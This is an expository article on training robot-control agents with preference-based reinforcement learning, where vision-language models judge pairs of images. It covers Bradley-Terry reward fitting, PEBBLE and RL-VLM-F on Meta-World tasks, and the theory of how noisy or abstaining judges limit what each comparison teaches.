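# Vision-language models as preference judges for training agents

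## Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the control program of a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and a learning algorithm makes behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. Preference-based reinforcement learning is for tasks whose reward is hard to write down. A judge compares two recordings of the agent and picks the one that comes closer to the goal, and a neural network learns from many such choices which states should receive a high reward. At first the judge was a person or a program simulating one. Since 2024 researchers have also used vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text.

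A VLM can compare tens of thousands of pairs of recordings without using any human time. But it can only rank two recordings if it can tell them apart, and early in training an agent mostly produces recordings in which nothing useful happens. How much harm this does depends on the method used to learn a reward from comparisons, which is several years older than VLM judges.

### A robot arm and a drawer

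In one task from Meta-World, the benchmark used in most trials of VLM judges, a simulated robot arm has to pull open a closed drawer. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced 50 such tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm, including opening doors, pressing buttons and sweeping a puck into a hole. At every time step, the control program reads 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal. It then outputs four numbers, three for a small movement of the gripper and one for the torque on its fingers.

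The policy is the rule that turns the 39 numbers into the four, and it is usually a neural network. A rollout, which many papers call a trajectory, is one recorded attempt at the task, and lasts 500 steps in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. A segment is the part of a rollout given to the judge, from a single image to the whole video.

A reward function gives each state a number. For the drawer, Yu and colleagues wrote one by hand:

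$$R = 5\,\big[\,L(\lVert t-o\rVert) + L(\lVert (o-h)\cdot\langle 3,3,1\rangle\rVert)\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is the position of the drawer, $t$ the position it should reach and $h$ the position of the gripper. The function $L$ equals 1 when a distance is within a small tolerance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The first term reaches its maximum of 5 points when the drawer is within 2 cm of its target. The second reaches its maximum of 5 when the gripper is within 1 cm of the drawer, with horizontal distance counting three times as much as vertical. Without the second term, an arm that has never touched the drawer would get almost no signal that moving towards it helps. Yu and colleagues use a separate measure, the success rate, to judge whether the policy works. This is typically the share of attempts that leave the object within a few centimetres of its goal.

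Somebody had to choose those weights and tolerances, and the simulator supplies exact coordinates. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) points out that outside a simulator, engineers have fitted accelerometers to doors to detect them opening and used thermal cameras to detect pouring.

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that a second set of hand-written rewards had replaced Meta-World's original set without proper documentation. For picking up and placing an object, the old reward peaked at around 1,200 per step and the new one peaks at 10. One multi-task learning method, PaCo, succeeded 26.2% of the time on a set of ten tasks under the old rewards and 73.6% under the new ones. Two papers' results on the same Meta-World task are therefore not comparable if they used different versions of the rewards.

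### Why compare instead of score

A reward for opening a drawer is easy to write, but a reward for scrambling an egg is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the egg example because it is not clear how to define success in terms of a robot's sensor readings. If the reward is a simple approximation, the agent often learns to maximise it without scrambling the egg. Lee and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when their simulated walker earned the maximum score from a hand-written reward while walking on one leg. With a reward learned from 200 comparisons by a human, it walked on both legs.

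Demonstrations don't help when a robot's body is very unlike a human's, and a person cannot score an agent through hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues instead collected a modest number of human judgements, fitted a reward model to them, and used it to score everything else. They asked for comparisons because people were far more consistent when comparing than when giving absolute scores. Someone rating a hovering gripper from 0 to 100 has no clear standard for choosing a number, but can usually tell which of two grippers is closer to opening a drawer.

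When a program supplied the judgements from the true reward, fitting a reward to comparisons also worked much better on the simulated robot tasks than fitting one to total scores. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

The clips were one to two seconds long, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. With 700 human answers per task, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks, although each result with human labels comes from a single run. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Atari was harder, and with 5,500 human labels the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing for people to judge.

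### From labels to rewards

The reward model has to turn "this one is better" into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. Write $\hat r(s)$ for the reward that the network gives to state $s$, and add it up over each segment to get totals $R_A$ and $R_B$. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A is

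$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Suppose the gripper has reached the drawer's handle in segment A and hovers above the table in segment B, and the network currently gives the segments total rewards of 2.0 and 1.0. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, the predicted probability that the judge will choose A is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$.

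Totals of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same probability, 0.73, because only the difference matters. Comparing segments of equal length therefore does not determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the network's output to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread before using it.

Fitting the network means minimising the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(A,B,y)} \big[\, y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

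The label $y$ is (1, 0) if the judge preferred A and (0, 1) if the judge preferred B. For "equally good", Christiano and colleagues used (½, ½), and they threw away pairs that the rater could not compare. In the drawer example, a vote for A costs −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and a vote for B costs about 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in totals is the prediction minus the label, so a vote for A pushes the two totals apart with a force of 0.27, while a vote for B pushes the other way with 0.73. A mistaken label on this pair pulls 2.7 times as hard as a correct one. (Pairs with almost equal totals are a different matter, and need some theory of their own.)

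As *B-Pref* (2021) notes, the formula assumes a judge whose answers are random in one specific way, and a judge who departs from this pattern can lead to poor inferences about the reward. Under the formula, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the reward gap between segments widens, but real people also misclick on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues handled that by assuming that 10% of answers are coin flips, which changes the 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71, and caps predictions at 0.95. This protects against careless mistakes but not against consistent bias. If a judge prefers smooth arm movements whatever the drawer is doing, the network will learn to reward smooth arm movements.

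### The training loop and PEBBLE

The judge has to keep labelling new behaviour as the policy changes, even though it would be more convenient to collect all the labels before training the agent. When Christiano and colleagues collected the labels first, the results were poor. The reward model had only seen early behaviour, so it captured only part of the goal, and the agent then maximised that part. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played rallies that repeated forever.

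Many later systems build on PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues' 2021 version of this loop. With their settings for opening the drawer, it runs as follows.

1. **Act.** The policy moves the arm, and the program stores every step, together with the reward that the current reward model gives it.
2. **Query.** Every 4,800 steps, the program picks 128 pairs of segments, each ten steps long, and the judge labels them.
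3. **Refit.** The program trains the reward model, in practice three small networks, on all the labels so far.
4. **Relabel.** The new reward model recomputes the reward of every stored step.
5. **Update the policy.** Between query sessions, a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic improves the policy using random batches of stored steps.

Relabelling makes it possible to reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues had chosen algorithms that learn only from fresh behaviour because these cope better with a changing reward, but such algorithms need far more practice. Soft actor-critic needs less because it learns from stored steps, but the stored rewards become outdated each time the reward model changes, and relabelling updates them. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 queries, relabelling alone improved performance considerably.

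By default, PEBBLE favours pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50/50, because labels for those pairs should be the most informative. On the walking task, this worked better than choosing pairs at random, but it made little difference on several simpler tasks.

Its other main idea concerns the start of training. An untrained policy twitches at random, and Lee and colleagues observed that a human teacher would find clips of this hard to judge. So before any query, PEBBLE spends 10,000 steps (twenty rollouts of 500 steps) on exploration, a form of warm-up. During this phase the reward has nothing to do with drawers. It is

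$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

where $s^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ among all the states visited so far. A state far from anything the arm has done before pays well, so the arm learns to reach as many different configurations as it can. In the four-legged walking task this improved both the speed of learning and the final result.

That result supports the original worry less than it seems to. In this and most other PEBBLE experiments, the judge was a scripted teacher, a program that always picks the segment with the higher total true reward. Because clips are never hard for such a program to tell apart, the gain must have come from the wider range of behaviour that the labels covered, not from easier judging. PEBBLE left open whether exploration also helps a judge that has to look at pictures.

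Lee and colleagues also had a practical reason to use a scripted teacher. They gave the drawer task budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 queries. At three to five seconds per query, a person would need 21 to 35 hours to get through the smaller budget for a single training run. On all six Meta-World tasks they tried, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. But a scripted teacher requires a known reward, and few people will answer 25,000 queries in its place.

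### Three ways to get a reward from a model that sees

The oldest approach skips both the judge and the fitted reward model. CLIP, an image-text similarity model, consists of one network for text and one for images, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. Its training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushes those of mismatched ones apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the similarity directly as the reward:

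$$r(s) = \frac{\text{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(l)\cdot \text{CLIP}_{\text{image}}(s)}{\lVert \text{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(l)\rVert\,\lVert \text{CLIP}_{\text{image}}(s)\rVert}$$

where $l$ is a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the image shows the current state. (They count CLIP as a VLM. It cannot answer a question, though, so it belongs in a separate category here.)

Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight poses with a simulated humanoid, and a human rater counted a rollout as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. Kneeling, standing up, raising the arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position all had a 100% success rate. Hands on hips reached 64%, and crossing the arms and standing on one leg got 0%. Standing on one leg may be impossible for a humanoid with round feet. Rocamonde and colleagues conjectured that hands on hips and crossed arms look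 too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to tell them apart.

Success on the kneeling task also depended heavily on how the scene was rendered and on model size. The success rate was 36% with the simulator's default appearance, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% with those textures and a different camera position. Three smaller CLIP models had a success rate of 0%, compared with 100% for the largest, even though agreement between the rewards and human labels improved smoothly with model size.

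Around the same time, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) used an off-the-shelf CLIP model to train a single agent on thousands of goals stated in language. These results are now dated because they concern models that output one similarity score per image, and they do not measure the visual abilities of current VLMs.

A VLM that answers in text can be asked to score how close an image is to the goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network can then learn to reproduce the scores. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL-VLM-F* that these raw scores are noisy and inconsistent, although the earlier papers they cite for this studied similarity models, not VLMs that answer in text. Christiano and colleagues had the same complaint about scores from people.

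The remaining option is to use the VLM as the rater, by giving it two segments and a sentence describing the goal and asking which segment is better. The formula, the loss and the loop can all stay the same. Wang and colleagues built this on top of PEBBLE, using single images as the segments.

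## The first system trained on a VLM's comparisons

Wang and colleagues presented RL-VLM-F (reinforcement learning from vision language foundation model feedback) at ICML in 2024. To learn a reward for a new task, the system needs images of the agent's practice and a short description of the goal. It does not need demonstrations, a hand-written reward or access to the simulator's code. Many later systems with VLM judges change one part of this design and keep the rest.

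### From two images to a label

RL-VLM-F uses PEBBLE's loop, with a VLM in place of the scripted teacher. It stores an image of every step. In the drawer task, it samples 40 pairs of stored images every 4,000 steps and sends them to the VLM to label. Refitting, relabelling and policy training work as in PEBBLE, but RL-VLM-F picks its pairs at random instead of looking for informative ones.

Each label takes two prompts. The first shows the VLM both images with three questions: what is in image 1, what is in image 2, and whether they differ in terms of achieving the goal. The VLM answers in free text. The second prompt contains the same questions and that answer, but no images. The model replies with 0 if image 1 achieves the goal better, 1 if image 2 does, and −1 if the text expresses uncertainty or there is no difference. A language model without vision could handle this second step, though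 Wang and colleagues used the same VLM for both. Because the second prompt has no images, a detail missing from the first answer cannot affect the label. For example, if the VLM describes both images as "a closed green drawer", the label cannot reflect that the drawer is open by a centimetre in one of them.

Only the goal changes from task to task. For the drawer task, it is "to open the drawer". For sweeping a cube into a hole, it is "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", which lets the judge compare two images even when the cube is far from the hole in both.

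Wang and colleagues exclude every pair labelled −1 from the reward model's training. These include pairs in which the judge rates both states equally good. Christiano and colleagues had kept such pairs. Without them, the reward model is never directly trained to value two states the same.

Each segment is one image, so the Bradley-Terry formula compares just two rewards. The last layer of the reward network keeps each reward between −1 and 1, so the two can differ by at most 2, and the predicted probability cannot exceed $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. This amounts to assuming that the judge gets even the clearest pair wrong about 12% of the time. In PEBBLE, the total rewards of two ten-step segments can differ by up to 20, which allows near-certain predictions.

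Only the judge and the reward model work from images. The policy still receives exact state values from the simulator, including the position of the drawer. The claim that the method needs no such information is true of the reward, but a real robot would need another way to locate the drawer.

### Seven simulated tasks

The easiest of the seven tasks is balancing a pole on a moving cart. Three tasks from Meta-World involve opening a drawer, pushing a soccer ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. The other three come from SoftGym, a simulator for soft materials and liquids, and involve folding a cloth diagonally, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. The shape of a crumpled cloth is hard to describe in words or code, which is one of the main arguments for judging from pictures.

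Wang and colleagues used Gemini-Pro as the judge for six tasks. It did badly at judging cloth folding, so they used GPT-4V for that task. Usage quotas kept them from trying GPT-4V on all the others.

| Task | Judge | Pairs per session | Steps between sessions | Maximum pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, soccer, sweeping | Gemini-Pro | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Cart and pole | Gemini-Pro | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
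| Rope, water | Gemini-Pro | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Cloth | GPT-4V | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |

The experiment compared different rewards while keeping the policy's training the same. One baseline had the same VLM score single images from 0 to 1. Two others used the similarity between the image and the goal sentence, measured with CLIP or a related model, BLIP-2. A fourth, RoboCLIP, compares a video of the whole rollout with a sentence, using a network trained on clips of human activities. Wang and colleagues ran it only on the Meta-World tasks. A scripted teacher also labelled pairs using each benchmark's own reward function, which should in theory give an upper limit. The results average five runs with different random seeds.

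RL-VLM-F beat all the automatic baselines on every task. CLIP and BLIP-2 solved only the cart-and-pole task. RoboCLIP did poorly on all three tasks it was tested on, but it works best with a video demonstration, which this comparison did not allow. RL-VLM-F matched or beat the scripted teacher on six of the seven tasks, all except cloth folding.

On the sweeping task, the system did better than an agent trained on a scripted teacher's comparisons, which was supposed to be the upper limit. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because the teacher's hand-written reward gives credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into a hole. Results from a scripted teacher therefore show how well an agent does when its training comparisons agree perfectly with a particular formula, and that formula may describe the task poorly.

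In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-ran RL-VLM-F with Gemini-2.0-Flash on every task except cloth folding, and reported a 100% success rate on all six. By the same measure, CLIP also reached 100% on the rope and soccer tasks, where Wang and colleagues had seen it struggle, but only 67% on sweeping, 33% on the drawer and 0% on the water. Chen and colleagues tested the best checkpoint from each of three runs on five episodes, so a policy that solved the task at one point and then got worse still counts as a success. Comparisons still outperform CLIP, but the size of the advantage depends a lot on how one measures success.

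### Why comparisons beat scores on the drawer

The baseline with direct scores is the most informative because it used the same VLM on the same schedule, also with an analysis prompt followed by an answer prompt. To see what the reward models had learned, Wang and colleagues ran them on an expert rollout in which the drawer goes from closed to open. The reward learned from comparisons broadly followed the drawer's movement, while the reward learned from scores stayed at zero throughout.

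Their likely explanation is that the VLM scored most of the training images 0, and the network then minimised its error by predicting 0 everywhere. For example, suppose 95 out of 100 stored images show a closed drawer, which the VLM scores 0, and five show a slightly open one, which it scores 0.3. A network that always outputs 0 is right on 95 images and has a mean squared error of only 0.0045, so learning to recognise an open drawer would reduce its error very little.

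Now draw random pairs from the same 100 images. In about 90% of them both drawers are closed, and if the judge answers −1, these pairs drop out. Nearly all the remaining pairs contain one closed and one open drawer, and their labels say that open is better. A network that gives every image the same reward predicts 50/50 for all of them, so each label pushes the two rewards apart with a force of 0.5. The closed drawers no longer swamp the open ones, because every remaining pair has one winner and one loser. (The price is that 90% of the queries produced nothing to train on.)

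This explains why comparisons can do better than scores, but it also suggests that part of the trouble lies in how the network fits the scores. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this by asking for coarse ratings such as "bad", "average" and "good", and changing the way the reward model learns from them. They started from an existing formula for the probability that a segment belongs to rating class $i$:

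$$P(i) \propto e^{-(\tilde R-b_i)(\tilde R-b_{i+1})}$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the segment's predicted reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the current training batch, and $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class. The exponent is positive only when $\tilde R$ lies between these boundaries, so the class whose range contains the prediction is the most probable. The program sets the boundaries so that each class contains as many segments as the judge assigned to it.

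Early in training, most ratings are "bad". When a whole batch is "bad", that class takes up the entire range, so nothing in the batch separates one segment from another. Luu and colleagues found that the reward model then tends to predict the most common class for every segment, even when the ratings are reasonable. They note that this problem is less severe with comparisons.

To fix this, they put examples of every class into every batch, gave rare classes more weight, and replaced cross-entropy with an absolute-error loss, which is less sensitive to wrong labels. The new loss helped most, and balancing the classes helped particularly on the drawer and sweeping tasks. With Gemini-1.5-Pro as the judge for both methods, the improved ratings worked about as well as RL-VLM-F on the drawer task and better on sweeping and soccer. The ratings also worked better on household tasks in the ALFRED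 simulator, where RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing.

The ALFRED result comes from a harsh test of comparisons, since both methods had 1,500 queries for 20 tasks, or 75 per task. The Meta-World budget was 10,000 queries, half the maximum that Wang and colleagues had allowed, and each result averages only three runs. Ratings also need some tuning. Two classes worked best for sweeping and three for the drawer, while four made both worse. Still, a rating needs one segment instead of two, and every answer goes into the training set. Wang and colleagues showed that comparisons beat scores from 0 to 1 fitted in the ordinary way. The advantage of comparisons over coarse ratings with balanced training is doubtful.

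### Does the analysis step help?

Wang and colleagues also tried a single prompt with the same three questions and an instruction to reply with only the label. They compared it with the two-stage version, in which the VLM writes out its analysis before giving a label, on four tasks (drawer, soccer, sweeping and rope). The two-stage version did better on three.

That result may not carry over to other judges. Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V date from 2023 and are long superseded. Chen and colleagues compared a bare request for a label with the same two-stage questions on four newer models, which are no longer the latest either. They used 100 pairs from each of ten tasks, six from RL-VLM-F and four from the game Minecraft. Averaged over the tasks, the label accuracies are:

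| Judge | Label only | Analysis, then label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56% | 68% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 57% | 67% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61% | 58% |

Abstentions count in these figures as "image 2 is not better", which was the right answer for half the pairs, so a judge that always abstained would score 50%. The analysis step helped two weak judges a good deal, made a third slightly worse, and did not change the strongest judge's average accuracy. Its effect on Gemini-2.0-Flash varied widely by task. Accuracy rose from 58% to 70% on the water task but fell from 82% to 62% on fighting a spider in Minecraft.

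Wang and colleagues' prompt can also introduce errors. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from it in *SPEAR* and found that their judge tended to favour the second image and sometimes attributed details of one image to the other. RL-VLM-F draws its pairs at random, so either image is equally likely to come second, and a preference for the second image adds random mistakes without consistently favouring one kind of state.

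### What the design assumes

Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the quality of a state is visible in an image or a sequence of images, and their experiments always used a single image. A single image cannot show whether a pole is swinging upright or about to fall, but the cart and pole task was easy enough that this did not matter. Luu and colleagues found single images sufficient for tasks with simple descriptions, but for more complicated tasks they had to show the VLM several images from a rollout, and sometimes the actions as well.

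A reward that depends only on the current state cannot express some goals, regardless of the number of images. Chen and colleagues built a small world in which an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. No position on the ring is better than any other, so an agent trained on a state-based reward failed. An agent succeeded when its reward came from comparing its current observation with an earlier one. They also scored the same expert demonstration with reward models from 512,000 and 942,000 steps into one training run, and the state-based rewards had changed substantially.

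Wang and colleagues also saw that the learned reward followed a noisy curve along the expert rollouts, with many local dips and peaks. A policy can get stuck at a peak, because moving on towards the goal lowers the reward for a while. Soft actor-critic takes later rewards into account, so it can cross a shallow dip if enough reward lies beyond it. Averaging over three reward models smoothed the curves, so the reward in any one run was probably rougher. The reward was still highest where the task was most complete for the drawer and soccer tasks, but not for sweeping. Yet sweeping is the task where RL-VLM-F beat the scripted teacher, so a reward can evidently be quite inaccurate and still train a good policy.

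In the Meta-World images, Wang and colleagues made the robot's arm transparent so that the VLM would concentrate on the object. They suggest that image-editing software could remove the arm from images of a real robot. But if the arm is invisible, two images of a closed drawer are identical wherever the gripper is. Meta-World's hand-written drawer reward gives half of its points for bringing the gripper to the drawer, and neither the VLM nor a reward model trained on the same images can reward this.

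The set-up made up for the missing guidance. Wang and colleagues moved the gripper's starting position close to the object in all three Meta-World tasks, and placed the camera so that the object was near the centre of the picture. In the SoftGym tasks, the agent starts with the corner of the cloth or the ends of the rope already in its grip, and the glass of water can only slide along a line. The agent doesn't have to find its way across the scene to the object in any of these manipulation tasks, so its random early movements are much more likely to change something that the judge can see. The results therefore give little evidence of how RL-VLM-F would cope with an agent that spends its first hours moving its arm without touching anything.

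Choosing pairs at random wastes queries in that early period, because while most images in the buffer show a closed drawer, most pairs show two closed drawers and the judge can only abstain or guess. Wang and colleagues found that their judge was right more often than wrong, and more accurate when the images differed more in progress, but random sampling does not favor such pairs. When Wu and colleagues re-ran RL-VLM-F on a drawer-opening task with a newer judge, it abstained on 55.5% of the queries.

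A follow-up, *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024), kept the random pairs, the two prompts and the removal of −1 labels, but applied them to a fixed set of recordings. This avoids the early stage of practice, but pairs that look alike can still use up queries. Wang and colleagues suggested choosing pairs that are both easy for the VLM to compare and informative for the reward model, but left this to future work.

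## Theory: what a comparison of two similar rollouts can teach

Early in training, most pairs in the drawer task show two drawers that are closed or nearly closed. The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss determine how a label on such a pair changes the reward model, and we can derive the effect in a few lines of algebra. The derivation assumes an error rate for the judge, and the result depends heavily on which pairs the judge mislabels.

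### One label, right or wrong

The model gives segments A and B rewards that differ by $d = R_A - R_B$, and the Bradley-Terry probability that the judge prefers A is $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. The label $y$ is 1 if the judge votes for A and 0 if it votes for B. Each label pushes $d$ by $y - \sigma(d)$, the gap between label and prediction. At a predicted tie, $d = 0$ and $\sigma(d) = 1/2$, so if A is the better segment, a correct label pushes $d$ by $+1/2$ and a wrong one pushes it by $-1/2$, which exactly cancels the correct one.

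How far a label moves the difference $d$ depends on how much the network's inputs differ between the two segments. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, so that $d = w\cdot x$, where $x$ is the difference between the two segments' features. Each label changes the weights $w$ in proportion to $(y-\sigma(d))\,x$. If the segments are nearly identical, $x$ is close to zero and the label hardly changes the weights, whether it is right or wrong. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), on choosing comparisons for language models, makes the same point with Fisher information, which measures how much information an observation gives about the weights. For one comparison, it is $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))\,xx^{\top}$. The factor $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$ is largest at a tie, when $d=0$, but $xx^{\top}$ is zero when the segments have the same features.

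When two rollouts both leave the drawer closed but the gripper in different places, neither is much better than the other. However, $x$ is not zero, so the update changes the weights on the gripper's position. These updates go in both directions and tend to cancel if the judge chooses at random, but they add up if it favors raised grippers.

### Where the fitted difference settles

Now suppose that A really is better and that the judge mislabels this kind of pair with a constant probability $e$. The average push is

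$$(1-e)(1-\sigma(d)) - e\,\sigma(d) = (1-e) - \sigma(d)$$

which is zero when $\sigma(d) = 1-e$, or

$$d = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

For any $e$ below one half this is positive, so the fitted difference has the right sign. But it shrinks as errors become more common. Wu and colleagues measured an average label accuracy of 61.5% on frames at most five apart in a demonstration and 99.7% on frames more than 30 apart. With $e = 0.385$ the difference settles at about 0.47, and with $e = 0.003$ at about 5.8. (RL-VLM-F's cap of 2 would stop it well short of that.)

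These values apply after a great many labels. With few labels, even the sign is uncertain. At $e = 0.385$, the majority of five independent labels is wrong 29% of the time, and it takes about 50 labels to bring that below 5%. Random errors average out with enough labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the scaling trend found with clean labels still held, with a slightly looser fit. But 300,000 labels is fifteen times the largest budget in RL-VLM-F.

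Some shrinkage is desirable, since two states that are almost equally good should get almost equal rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who pick the better option with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward and $\beta$ sets how careful they are. Substituting $1-e = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$ into the formula above gives $d = \beta\Delta$. The reward learned from a careless annotator is therefore the true reward scaled down, and rescaling the reward model's output, as Christiano and colleagues did, undoes most of the damage.

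### Close in worth, or hard to see

That result assumes $\beta$ is the same for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lets it vary. A comparison can be hard because the options are close in value, or because the difference between them is large but hidden. The Bradley-Terry model represents both cases as a small difference in reward. The paper is about human raters, but the algebra holds for any judge, and it leads to an example in which the fitted ranking is wrong even though the majority prefers the better option in every pair.

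This example uses a drawer, and its numbers are invented. In the picture of the fully open drawer, the gripper blocks most of the view.

| Pair | Share of labels for the better state |
|---|---|
| Fully open against half open | 55% |
| Fully open against closed | 60% |
| Half open against closed | 90% |

If the judge sees each pair equally often, training stops changing a state's reward only when its predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The fully open drawer wins 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15 comparisons out of two, the half-open one 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35, and the closed one 0.50. A state with more predicted wins must have a higher reward, so the half-open drawer gets the highest. Solving for the rewards gives 0 for closed, 0.96 for fully open and 1.25 for half open. An agent trained on this reward would do best to stop with the drawer half open, and more labels would make the reward estimates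 more precise without correcting their order.

Xing proves that a single reward per state can reproduce the judge's choices only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Around this loop they add up to 0.20 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.99.

If the judge is wrong more often than right about some kind of pair, the reward model learns the opposite of the goal for those pairs. At $e = 0.6$, for example, the fitted difference is −0.41. Overall accuracy does not reveal this. Two judges could both be 80% accurate but make different kinds of errors. The first guesses at random on the 40% of pairs that are near-ties and gets the rest right. The second always prefers a smooth arm that misses the drawer to a jerky arm that pulls it open. The first judge's errors would do little harm, because the states it confuses are worth almost the same. The second judge's errors would train the agent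 to move smoothly without opening the drawer.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe such differences with a noise function, $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$, the probability that the judge flips the correct label for rollouts $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. A constant $N$ spreads errors evenly. One of their other examples is

$$N(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{1}{\lVert \tau_1-\tau_2\rVert^2}\right)$$

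which concentrates errors on similar rollouts. They argue that wrong labels on these usually do less harm to the reward model, because the true rewards are similar too. The function is harsher than confusion, though. Once the distance falls to 1, it flips every label, whereas a judge who cannot tell two rollouts apart should be wrong about half the time. A simulated judge like this is systematically wrong about close pairs.

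### How much one query can tell

Information theory puts a number on the value of a query. Before the judge answers, suppose that either segment is equally likely to be the better one, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. With probability $a$ the judge abstains, and the whole bit remains. Otherwise it answers with accuracy $p$, and the remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

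On average the query therefore removes

$$1 - a - (1-a)H(p) = (1-a)\,(1-H(p))$$

bits. No method of fitting the reward can extract more than this from the answer about which segment is better.

In Wu and colleagues' results, the model abstained on 75.9% of queries about nearly identical frames and 28.3% of queries about distant ones. Multiplying the share of queries answered by the information per answer gives 0.241 × 0.0385, or about 0.009 bits per query, for the nearly identical frames and 0.717 × 0.97, or about 0.70, for the distant ones. One query about a distant pair therefore gives about as much information as 75 queries about a close one. The figures for distant frames average only two tasks, against four for the close ones, but the ratio is still nearly 60 for drawer opening alone.

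Lower accuracy accounts for more of the lost information than abstention does. When $p$ is near ½, $1-H(p)$ is roughly $2.9\,(p-½)^2$, so halving the judge's edge over chance cuts the information to a quarter. Xing derives the same square law in terms of rewards, showing that the number of labels needed to tell which of two options is better grows as $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$.

The bound rests on assumptions that a real judge can break:

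- **Balanced true labels.** If the reward model can already predict the answer, there is less than one bit to learn, and the query is worth less than the formula gives.
- **Symmetric errors.** Take a judge that is always right when the second image is better and right only 23% of the time when the first is. Its average accuracy is also 61.5%, but each answer carries 0.13 bits instead of 0.04 for a learner that knows about the bias. With RL-VLM-F's random order, and a fit that ignores it, such a bias does act like symmetric noise. A liking for smooth movements does not.
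- **Independent errors.** Asking the same VLM about the same pair ten times may well produce the same mistake ten times, and then the bits do not add up.

### Why disagreement selects hard pairs

If close pairs teach so little, it makes sense to query other pairs. One popular selection rule, an option in PEBBLE, is to query the pairs on which PEBBLE's three reward networks disagree most. But *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, this rule favours segments with similar returns (total rewards).

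Let the true returns be $r_1 \ge r_2$, with $\Delta = r_1 - r_2$. Each network's estimate of a return is the true value plus an independent normal error with the same standard deviation $c$. The estimated difference is then normal with mean $\Delta$ and variance $2c^2$, and the network turns it into a preference probability $\hat P$ through $\sigma$. The variance of $\hat P$ across networks has no exact formula, but Mu and colleagues use a standard approximation:

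$$\text{Var}[\hat P] \approx \mu(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac1t\right), \quad \mu = \sigma(\Delta/t), \quad t = \sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{4}c^2}$$

Since $t$ does not depend on the pair, only $\mu(1-\mu)$ varies, and it peaks at $\mu=½$, where the returns are equal. With $c=1$ the variance is about 0.063 at $\Delta=0$, 0.022 at $\Delta=3$ and 0.006 at $\Delta=5$. Because $\sigma$ is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, the same spread in estimated returns produces a wide spread in probabilities near a tie and almost none when one segment has a much higher return. The human labellers in Mu and colleagues' study also made the most mistakes on pairs with similar returns.

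This result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. A network that overrates one picture of a closed drawer will overrate a near-copy by almost the same amount, so the errors cancel in the difference. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.99, the variance at $\Delta=0$ drops from 0.063 to about 0.001, below that of the clear pair with $\Delta=5$. The proposition is therefore of little use for near-duplicates. It applies to segments that look different but are worth about the same, such as two closed drawers with the gripper in different corners, which are common early on.

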